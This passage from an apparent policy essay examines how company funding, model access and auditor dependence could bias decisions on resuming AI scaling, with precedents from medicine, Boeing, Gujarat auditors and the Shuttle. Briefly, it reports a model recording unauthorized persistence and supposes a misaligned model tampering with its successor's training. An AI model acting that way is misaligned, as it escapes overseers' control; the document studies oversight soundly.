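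Oostrom attributes most of this difference to publication, because it shrank when unpublished trials were included and was smaller once journals required registration. Oostrom found no sign that sponsors had designed their trials differently in any observable way. We can't conclude from this that industrial selection matters less than hiding results, because Oostrom deliberately compared trials that used the same standard outcomes, which leaves out the kind of choice that misled the cardiologists. Alignment researchers have no standard outcome, so a company could influence both which tests they use and which results people see.

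The FDA's files also protected it from much of the bias that misled doctors. Whoever decides whether AI scaling can resume would face the same bias as the doctors unless companies had to hand over every test they ran.

### Who pays for alignment research?

Philanthropy pays for much of the safety research done outside companies. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates what the main grantmakers gave in 2025 and will give in 2026. The figures are often best guesses. They cover AI safety broadly, including policy work and training as well as alignment research, but exclude what companies spend on their own safety staff.

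| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Who is behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Large donors whom it advises |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Swiss non-profit |
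| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Jaan Tallinn |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave about 70% of the 2025 total. A researcher whose approach it disliked would have had few other sources of large grants, so its preferences, like those of companies, could shape the field.

Philanthropic money also increasingly depends on the AI industry. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is a stake in a frontier developer. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next wave of safety philanthropy depends on AI companies going public. If so, a long halt could reduce the money available for the research needed to end it. Some donors would also become richer if scaling resumed, even if they never spoke to a company about their grants.

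Public money is much scarcer. A government body runs the UK's Alignment Project, but the funding comes from a mix of public, company and philanthropic sources. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project has £27 million from backers including the Canadian and Australian governments' AI safety institutes, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. More than 800 teams applied, and 60 projects received grants after reviews by outside experts and a moderation board.

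OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not influence which projects the institute chooses. This should prevent the simple kind of selection in the example of the 200 teams, as long as the institute doesn't choose projects with future donations in mind. It might not prevent the subtler kind that Holman and Bruner found with their independent funder. The institute judged applicants partly on the team's capability, and a team that had already received company money and computing power would tend to look more capable.

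The institute said in February 2026 that a second round would open that summer. Its page *The Alignment Project* now says that applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

Many research groups have several kinds of funder. FAR.AI, a non-profit safety laboratory, obtained more than $30 million in commitments during 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn's fund among the main supporters, along with a fund supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A laboratory with several funders can more easily risk displeasing one of them, though this helps less if they all like the same results.

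### Who controls the models and the results?

Companies can also influence research by deciding who gets to study their models. OpenAI points out that some alignment research needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, which independent researchers often lack. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access for evaluating safety, but Huo (2026) reports in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that the pilot programme appears much more restrictive. Outside evaluators, whom governments might rely on to judge a milestone, similarly depend on the companies.

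Companies sometimes support research with model access or computing instead of cash. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's model-training service and lists research directions the company finds promising, while inviting other ideas. The grants are for work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer has much less power to stop unwelcome research on such a model, because researchers can keep using it without the developer's permission. But the results may not carry over to the more capable models that a decision about scaling would concern.

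The right to publish matters as much as access, since selective publication accounts for most of the tilt that Oostrom found. A company can grant researchers this right in a contract. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* reports that the funded teams will control their own conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive findings. Grants for alignment research could easily include the same terms, but these would not cover companies' internal tests, which probably far outnumber those by outsiders.

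No study appears to have shown that funding has tilted the results of alignment research, and nobody seems to have done an equivalent of the Cochrane review. The nearest thing is *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a dataset of 323 events, 129 actors and 18 research directions from 2005 to June 2026. Its compiler found that money and researchers' attention rarely align, and that one tends to follow the other by years. This is some evidence that funders don't simply steer the field, but the dataset doesn't compare the results reported by researchers with different funders.

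A better study would copy Oostrom's approach and compare tests of the same AI model by teams with different funders. It would also need the unpublished tests, which only the developers have for most frontier models. Until then, the case that company money would tilt a milestone depends on theoretical models and the record in medicine. That record makes some tilt likely, but it is little help in estimating how large the tilt would be.

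### Would the field do better without company money?

Companies have the best access to frontier models and employ many of the people who understand them, so excluding them would slow the research that a halt is supposed to allow time for. It might also exclude some useful critics. Holman and Bruner note that many company-funded researchers had leading roles in CAST. Their argument is about which methods get funded, and it doesn't depend on distrusting any particular scientist.

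The companies do publish unfavourable results about their own systems. The technical report on the Beam model, for instance, records cases of unauthorized persistence. Such disclosures give outsiders something to investigate. But antidepressant makers published some of their negative trials too, and only the FDA's files revealed how many others they had left unpublished. Publishing a bad result also does a company fairly little harm while it remains free to train the next model. It would do far more harm during a halt, if the same result could keep scaling suspended for another year, so companies' past openness may not predict how open they would be then.

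Funders who favour a halt could create the opposite bias. Tallinn's priorities include speed limits on AI, veto committees and off-switches, though his fund also supports work on beneficial uses. Suppose the strict test wrongly fails a safe model 30% of the time and the lenient one does so 5% of the time. If a funder renewed grants only for teams that reported a failure, 86% of its teams would end up using the strict test, and false alarms among safe models would rise from 17.5% to about 26%. Such a funder could be as sincere as the company.

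This bias now has less money behind it than the other. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to give about an eighth as much in 2026 as the OpenAI Foundation, and AI companies can add their own money to the other side. A false alarm is also easier to correct, because researchers can keep testing during a halt. But the two biases would not reliably cancel out. Each side might pay for its own tests and cite its own literature, and a judge looking for the "broad scientific consensus" that some proposals require might never find one. Pooling the money, as the Alignment Project does in part, could help if whoever chose the projects also funded both kinds of test.

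## What happens when the judge depends on the company being judged?

Funders can bias the evidence that reaches a judge, but a company may also be able to influence the judge directly, which could be easier because there are fewer judges than researchers. When the judge is a government regulator, economists call the result regulatory capture. Private auditors and outside evaluators can come to depend on a company in much the same way, especially if the company chooses them.

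The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of this problem, that industries usually get regulation because they want it, and that it is "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit. A government can keep out new competitors or hold up prices, and an industry can offer politicians votes and money in return. Each company gains a lot from a favourable rule, while members of the public usually lose too little to organise against it. In the early 1930s, for example, American states limited the weight of trucks, which competed with railways. Stigler found that the limits tended to be higher where farmers owned many trucks and lower where trucks threatened the railways most. A decision to resume AI scaling would have a similar imbalance between AI companies and the public.

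### Money, jobs, information and outlook

The most obvious way a company can influence its judge is through money, including campaign donations and fees that pay for a regulator's staff, as drug companies' fees do at the FDA. Officials may also hope for a job in the industry. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them.

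A regulator may also rely on the industry for information. Officials who cannot check a company's claims have to trust the company or find somebody else who can, and in AI most of the people with that ability work for the companies or recently left them. Regulators may also come to share the industry's outlook, which is harder to detect. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture, and argues that before the 2008 financial crisis regulators adopted bankers' views partly because they met bankers often and respected their status.

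*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter (who also led the study of FDA deadlines) and David Moss, objects that people often allege capture on weak evidence. A decision that helps an industry may also help the public, and regulators can make bad decisions out of ignorance or haste. Carpenter and Moss call it capture only if the industry has deliberately and repeatedly turned regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. A critic therefore has to say what the public interest required and show that the regulator departed from it and that the industry intended this.

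A judge may be lenient for reasons other than hoping to work for the company. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues (2014) studied state and federal supervisors who took turns examining the same American banks, and found that the federal ones lowered banks' ratings about twice as often. They linked the difference partly to how much weight each side gave to local economic conditions, and found no support for the explanation that state officials were hoping for jobs at the banks.

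A recent decision about AI raises the same problem. A draft presidential order of May 2026 would have given the US government 90 days to review powerful models, but the order that President Trump signed in June allowed only 30. In PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, consultant Craig McDonogh attributes the delay in signing to objections from the industry and from David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser. One person's account is some evidence of influence, but nobody has shown that 90 days would have served the public better.

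Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, where the regulation still does some good. A weakly captured judge of research milestones might still block the most reckless restarts. But its approval could reassure people who would otherwise have been more careful, which might make it worse than having no judge.

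### The Boeing 737 MAX

Internal documents let investigators of the Boeing 737 MAX show in detail how a company influenced the approval of its own product. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let employees of aircraft manufacturers do some of its certification work, because they know the designs best. Since 2009, Boeing had selected and managed these employees under FAA supervision. The FAA office supervising Boeing had about 45 staff to oversee about 1,500 of them. The FAA at first delegated about a third of the 737 MAX's certification plans, but by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the transportation department's inspector general.

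The new aircraft had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings led it to push the nose down repeatedly on two flights, and both crashed, killing 346 people.

Boeing wanted the FAA to let pilots of the older 737 fly the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if that training was required. This gave Boeing a strong reason to present MCAS as a minor change.

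In September 2020, a US House committee published its findings on the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure and judged that this would be catastrophic. At least four of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. At a 2013 meeting, Boeing staff worried that calling MCAS a new function would lead to more certification work and training, and decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. One of the FAA's representatives agreed. In a 2016 survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

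Boeing also made MCAS much more powerful in 2016 without making sure the FAA officials who set training requirements knew. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials. Prosecutors charged one of the pilots, but a jury acquitted him.

These findings come closer than most to the evidence Carpenter and Moss ask for, because they document Boeing's intent as well as its benefit. But delegation does not explain everything. After the first crash, the FAA's analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency let airlines keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came about three months after the estimate.

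The FAA grounded the MAX in March 2019 and allowed it to return in November 2020. Airlines had to install new software that compared two sensors, pushed the nose down only once each time it was triggered, and never overpowered the pilot. They also had to separate some wiring, test the sensors, fly each aircraft without passengers, and train pilots in a simulator. The FAA took back the job of issuing a safety certificate for each new MAX. European regulators did their own review and approved the aircraft in January 2021, and China's did so in December 2021.

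Boeing pressed for an early end to the 737 MAX grounding, as AI companies might during a halt in scaling. In December 2019, the head of the FAA told Boeing's chief executive that the company's timetable was unrealistic and raised the concern that its public statements seemed designed to rush the agency. A Senate committee later reported a whistleblower's claim that Boeing staff had coached pilots during a 2020 simulator test of their reaction time to an MCAS failure. The FAA said the report contained unsubstantiated allegations. If the claim is true, Boeing interfered with one of the tests used to decide whether to end the grounding.

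The conditions for the MAX's return to service could be specific because investigators knew what had caused the crashes. Governments that halted AI scaling before a disaster would have no known causes to base conditions on. Even good conditions can miss the next problem. In January 2024, a panel blew off a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had failed to reinstall four bolts. The FAA was certifying every new MAX itself at the time, so a regulator that takes a task back from a company may still not do it well.

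### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides some of the best evidence about what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Certain industrial plants there had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to change this arrangement at randomly chosen plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

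The two-year experiment covered 473 plants. The 240 control plants continued to choose and pay their auditors. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had independent engineers recheck a random 20% of the readings soon after the auditors' visits. In the second year, these auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

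The control group's auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit, whatever the actual level. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the rechecks indicated that 59% did. Across all the pollutants, about 30% of their readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. Auditors under the new arrangement did this about 80% less often, which would be roughly 6% of readings.

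The plants also polluted less. In a survey at the end of the experiment, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the control group. The drop was modest, but most of it came from the heaviest polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish.

Because the researchers assigned plants to the two groups at random, the package as a whole almost certainly caused these changes. The difference came from the auditors' incentives rather than from who they were, since some auditors worked in both groups and reported more honestly in the reformed one. But we can't tell how much of the effect came from assigning auditors at random, paying them from a common fund or rechecking their work, because every plant in the reformed group got all three. The accuracy bonus came later, but it applied to the whole group, so its effect is also hard to separate.

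In principle, any one of these reforms might be enough. Suppose an AI auditor hopes to earn $50 million in future fees from a developer, and failing the developer's safety method would halve the chance of getting them, at an expected cost of $25 million. If someone exposed a false pass, the auditor would lose $200 million of other business. With a 10% chance of exposure, the expected loss is $20 million, so an auditor who cared only about money would give the false pass. Rechecks that raised the chance to 20% would raise the expected loss to $40 million, making the honest verdict more profitable. Random assignment would also remove the incentive to give a false pass, because failing the method would no longer reduce the auditor's future fees. Nobody knows whether either reform alone would have been enough in Gujarat.

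Rechecking an audit would be harder for AI than for air pollution. An engineer can remeasure the same kind of particles at the same chimney, but nobody has a trusted way to measure whether a model is deceptive. A second team could at least repeat the auditor's tests, which would catch invented or cherry-picked results but not a bad test.

Random selection can also waste what officials know. In a related experiment in Gujarat, the same researchers roughly doubled the number of inspections by adding visits to randomly chosen plants, and found little effect on pollution. The regulator was already aiming its own inspections at the plants it suspected most. An AI regulator might do best to assign auditors at random but choose for itself which companies and risks to examine more closely.

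### Who evaluates AI companies now?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators of AI could only send questions to a model and read its answers, as any customer can. The few with more access usually worked under confidential contracts, and developers could influence when an assessment took place, what it covered and what became public. Evaluators relied on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

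METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, avoids most of the financial dependence on AI companies because it is funded by donations and has a policy on conflicts of interest. It still depends on companies for access to their models, and they also give it free usage. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected how it designed a pilot assessment. METR offered participants a "silent exit option", which presumably let a company withdraw without METR announcing it. Companies also saw a draft of the report a week before publication, though METR did not ask for their approval.

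Limited access can make a test inconclusive. In June 2026, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and the tasks were too easy to show the limit of its abilities. METR judged it unlikely that the model could fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic.

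Testing a finished model can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and that these risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. For instance, a misaligned model might tamper with the training of its successor. The argument seems right, though Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it has been moving towards becoming an embedded evaluator itself.

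Embedded evaluators work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says they can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about building and releasing it, and talk to staff. They can also report incidents and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. This would help in judging a research milestone, because an evaluator who saw the failed attempts would know how many came before a success.

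Six METR employees began working at Anthropic in October 2026. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to remove certain sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which reported the first results, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic used its power to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose the removal. But much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders cannot check which is best.

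METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A completely captured evaluator would probably not have said this. Still, this was an easier test of independence than a resumption decision would be, because the disagreement did not stop Anthropic from training anything.

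In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that accounting rules would generally disqualify an auditor who had lived with or dated the people being audited. These ties are an example of Kwak's cultural channel, and donations from outside the industry do not remove them. However, Gyges shows only that METR has conflicts of interest, not that they changed any of its findings, which Carpenter and Moss would want to see.

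The comparison with banking is also weak. Amodei cited government bank supervisors, who may work inside the banks they oversee, as a precedent for embedded evaluators. But a bank can't send away its supervisors, who have legal powers to make it change its behaviour. Anthropic voluntarily invited METR and could presumably end the arrangement. That would embarrass the company, and Amodei argues that good safety practices help it recruit, which pushes competitors to copy them. Concern for its reputation might protect evaluators in ordinary times, but it would be less reliable if their report were the only obstacle to the company's next model. Amodei's proposed law would help by making embedded evaluators compulsory.

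Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. This standard is sensible, but the arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture will test it. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 the two companies announced a joint group to bring Anthropic's models to Accenture's clients. A negative evaluation of those models could therefore hurt Accenture's own sales. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that there is no settled way to fund them.

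### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord sets out four layers of control over frontier models, including an external auditor or evaluator, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord creates no legal requirements, though it mentions that laws might eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

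The accord had no deadlines at first, but the companies agreed on some in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| What the accord asks for | Who does it | Agreed date |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on models' abilities and alignment, and on unintended hacking | The company | Timetable by December 31, 2026; minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
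| Checks that the controls operate as intended | An internal team | Team in place by December 31, 2026 |
| An independent assessment of whether the controls work | An external auditor or evaluator | Hired by December 31, 2026; no date for finishing |
| Oversight of the findings and of any repairs | An independent committee of the board | First review meeting, as an aim, by January 31, 2027 |

Each company chooses its own auditor, as the control plants did in Gujarat. The company also sets its own minimum standards, and has until a month after hiring the auditor to finish them. An auditor could therefore find that the controls met the standards even if nobody had asked whether the standards were high enough. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board and has no power to stop training.

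Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An audit firm could help design a company's controls, agree to examine only some of them, and then issue a favourable report that customers mistake for a broad endorsement. These omissions are real, although Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter accreditation. They might matter little while the accord only encourages better practice, but they would matter a lot if a government later accepted these audits as evidence for resuming scaling.

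### What reformers recommend

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. They call the lowest level, at which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, the peak of current practice, and recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI. They recommend the second level, which involves more access and less trust, as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. This is a serious problem for resumption criteria because a company waiting to restart would have an unusually strong reason to deceive its auditor. METR said the methods it used in its 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage would not work against a developer trying to game the review. Brundage and colleagues consider that review one of the first audits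 to reach even the lowest level.

They agree with the lesson from Gujarat that an auditor's fee should not depend on its findings. But this isn't enough if the auditor hopes for more work from the same company, so they want alternatives to payment by the audited company, with progress by the end of 2026. They also recommend public disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people moving between auditors and AI companies. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against the company. A new body, with standards approved by the government, would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo and other organisations that would get more business under these proposals.

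Some of these rules are hard to apply in such a small industry. In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. A firm that audited only the accord's six signatories, for equal fees, would get about 17% from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI might need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other kinds of client. They would also let recent company employees do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor without such ties, because long waiting periods could exclude many of the few people with enough expertise.

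*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, considers how to implement SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. Under the law, companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and public bodies can check their claims. The report recommends that California strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI and make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents. It also says the state must prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. These measures would give officials more information of their own, but they would still start with the companies' account.

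One of the report's writers has since moved to Anthropic, and one of its advisers to OpenAI. These moves show how hard it would be to find a judge with the necessary expertise and no past or future connection to the industry. They do not show that either company influenced the report, and companies have good reason to hire people who understand the law.

Even an independent auditor would face an unsolved scientific problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Two honest auditors could therefore examine the same model and reach opposite conclusions, and a company free to choose between them could hire the one who thought the model was safe.

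## When earlier halts were lifted, had their conditions been met?

Regulators, funders and scientists have halted dangerous work before, and sometimes the people who wanted to restart it met the conditions, as Boeing did by making specific repairs to the 737 MAX. Sometimes whoever was in charge waived a condition and accepted the risk it was supposed to remove. Officials can also replace a condition with a procedure, so that work restarts once a committee exists to review it, whether or not anyone has shown that the work is safe.

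| Halt | Who set the conditions | Who judged them | State of the conditions at the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Shuttle, 2003–2005 | Accident investigators | NASA, advised by an outside task group | 12 of 15 met, three waived |
| Bird flu experiments, 2012–2013 | The researchers | The researchers | Vague aims, declared met "in some countries" |
| US funding for riskier virus research, 2014–2017 | The White House | The White House and the health department | Replaced by a review procedure |
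| Recombinant DNA, 1974–1976 | Leading researchers | Researchers, then their main funder | Partly met, with graded precautions for the rest |
| Deepwater drilling, 2010 | The US Interior Department | The US Interior Department | New rules issued, but a key condition met only later |

These halts are well known partly because people argued about them or copied them, so they can't show how often judges waive conditions. They are better evidence of how judges do it, because the people involved left detailed records. The outcome of a restart also doesn't settle whether the decision was sensible, since a reckless decision can turn out well.

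### The Space Shuttle after Columbia

The Space Shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven. During launch, a piece of foam insulation had come off the external fuel tank and damaged the left wing. Accident investigators made 29 recommendations and wanted NASA to carry out 15 of them before the next flight. NASA's head promised to follow them to the letter, according to Spaceflight Now, and appointed an outside task group to assess whether the agency had done so. While the Shuttle was grounded, NASA was losing time rather than profit. It needed the Shuttle to finish building the International Space Station, and in 2004 the president ordered it to retire the fleet by 2010.

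The Return to Flight Task Group's *Executive Summary* (2005) concluded that NASA had fully met 12 of the 15 recommendations. The other three, which probably mattered most for preventing another Columbia, were to stop the tank shedding debris, to make the Shuttle better able to survive impacts, and to develop a way to inspect and repair its heat shield in orbit. The 12 that NASA met included digitising photographs and requiring two people to be present when workers sealed part of the vehicle, so the count made NASA look closer to ready than it was. The task group said the unmet recommendations did not mean the Shuttle was unsafe, and left the decision to NASA's Administrator. NASA decided to fly, which waived the three unmet conditions, but it did so unusually openly because anybody could read which ones they were.

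Discovery took off on July 26, 2005. *Foam loss grounds shuttle fleet again* (Harwood, 2005) reports that engineers had been confident the tank would lose nothing larger than a marshmallow. A little over two minutes into the flight, a piece of foam about a yard long broke away from a ramp on the tank. It missed the shuttle, but a senior manager said it could have been "really bad" if it had come off earlier, in thicker air. Managers had considered removing the ramp before the flight but decided it was safe, partly because it had caused few problems. NASA grounded the fleet again the day after launch.

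The Shuttle next flew in July 2006. NASA had removed the ramp, but its chief engineer and its head of safety still opposed the launch because other foam might come off. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing that the crew of a damaged Shuttle could shelter in the Space Station. That flight and the next 20 returned safely. This is only weak evidence that Griffin was right, because a Shuttle with a 1% chance of disaster on each flight would have an 81% chance of completing 21 flights.

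Richard Covey, who co-chaired the task group, defended NASA's approach after Discovery's flight. *Report Questions Some NASA Procedures* (Kestenbaum, 2005) quotes him as saying "You have to go fly to learn a lot of things". His argument is reasonable, and a new camera on the tank did film the foam coming off. But the task group had noted that NASA planned its "test flights" as much to supply the Space Station as to test the Shuttle.

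Seven of the task group's members were much more critical. In an annex to the *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, Crippen, Daniel and colleagues (2005) described how NASA had changed its standards when it could not meet them. Managers found that they probably couldn't certify the Shuttle as safe from debris, so they renamed the certification reviews "verification" reviews. At the first of these, they said they had set no criteria for success. When a task clearly would not be finished before the launch, they declared it no longer mandatory. Staff also submitted unfinished paperwork to the task group, sometimes asking what it would take for the group to "pass the recommendation".

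The clearest example was NASA's debris calculations. NASA divided the impact the Shuttle could survive by the impact it was likely to suffer, so a ratio of 1 meant it would just survive. In February 2005, using worst-case assumptions, the ratio was below 1 in almost every case. The next day, the programme proposed using best estimates instead. Under the new rules, a danger was classed as "remote" if its ratio was at least 1.5, and as "infrequent", a more worrying category, if it was lower. One part of the tank scored 1.1, and midway through an April review, managers announced that 1.5 was only a guideline. The task group asked whether the tank would change once the final results arrived and was told "no, that's why we're changing the models".

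The change of method had some justification. Crippen and colleagues acknowledged that the worst-case calculation already contained safety margins, and that everybody thought the worst cases were unlikely to all happen together. But the programme changed the test after seeing the result. Griffin, who became Administrator in April 2005, ordered better probability estimates and made managers treat ice on the tank as a serious danger. The launch slipped to July so that workers could install a heater. An official willing to delay a restart can therefore improve it, even if some conditions remain unmet.

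According to Government Executive's *Task force members rap NASA effort to return shuttle to flight* (2005), the leader of NASA's return-to-flight effort complained that the seven critics on the task force had rewritten their criticism after the launch. The seven said they had written all of it beforehand. Either way, they gave dates and named documents for many of their examples, so hindsight alone can't explain the criticism.

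Crippen and colleagues also blamed deadlines. NASA grounded the shuttle for two and a half years, but the official launch date was never more than about 12 months away. Engineers told the task group that they would have chosen different solutions if they had known how long the halt would last. Yet the full task group marked the recommendation about schedule pressure as met, because NASA had introduced new planning tools. The criticism most relevant to research milestones is about the repair technique. They argued that nobody can schedule research reliably, so NASA should not have made the technique a condition unless it was prepared to keep the shuttle grounded without it.

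### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied an earlier Shuttle disaster, the loss of Challenger in 1986, and blamed "normalization of deviance". People get used to departing from their own standards because nothing terrible follows, and eventually they stop noticing. Hot gas was not supposed to damage the rubber seals in Challenger's boosters. When it did on earlier flights, engineers studied the damage, judged it tolerable and flew again, then treated somewhat worse damage as normal too. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan argued that managers had mostly followed the rules and had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives, but that budgets and schedules had shaped what they regarded as acceptable.

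NASA came to accept foam loss in a similar way. Its own requirements prohibited the tank from shedding damaging debris, but Shuttles came back with more than 15,000 marks of damage, mostly from their own parts. Because foam had never destroyed a Shuttle, managers cited "flight history" as a reason to accept the risk. Yet even if foam had a 1% chance of destroying the Shuttle on each flight, there would have been a 32% chance of losing none to foam in the 112 flights before Columbia's last. Crippen and colleagues found managers using the same reasoning after Columbia to accept the risk of ice damage to doors on the Shuttle's underside.

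A judge who waives a condition for resuming AI scaling could fall into the same habit. Each new model that caused no disaster would make the waived condition look less necessary, even if nobody had learned why the model behaved well. Restarting in small steps doesn't prevent this, and may make it worse by giving the judge more uneventful steps to cite.

### Making viruses more dangerous

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use as a model for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily from person to person. In January 2012, 39 researchers, including the leaders of both teams, agreed to stop this kind of work for 60 days (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States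 Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

Researchers kept the moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses going for a year. CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) describes its aims as explaining the benefits of the research, describing the safety measures, and giving governments and organisations time to review their policies. None of these aims required anybody to show that the work was safe, so the researchers could meet them largely by talking. In January 2013, 40 researchers declared that the aims "have been met in some countries" and nearly met in others. The researchers making this judgement were also the ones losing time to the moratorium. The United States had not finished its rules, and Kawaoka had to wait for them, but Fouchier planned to restart within weeks the part of his work that had no American funding.

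The molecular biologist Richard Ebright called the decision to lift the moratorium "premature and irresponsible" because nobody had carried out an independent assessment of the risks and benefits. In an editorial, *Nature* also regretted the lack of an assessment, but credited the year-long moratorium with clearer explanations of safety precautions and closer scrutiny of the claimed benefits.

A second halt followed in October 2014, after several accidents at American government laboratories, including one that contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1. The U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for research likely to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The halt would end when a "robust and broad deliberative process" led to a new policy. Officials expected this to take less than a year, but it took more than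 three.

This condition was purely procedural, so officials could meet it by adopting almost any policy after enough consultation, however dangerous the research turned out to be. The process did produce a risk assessment, but the assessment could not decide the matter by itself. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, commissioned it from the company Gryphon Scientific. The government's advisory board on biosecurity (NSABB, 2016) advised on its design.

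Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, describes an eight-month study of how much the risk changed when researchers modified a virus. Such a study can show which experiments add the most danger, but somebody else has to decide how much danger is acceptable. The study was also hard for outsiders to check. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report*, complained of having less than a month to comment on about a thousand pages, and examined only one chapter.

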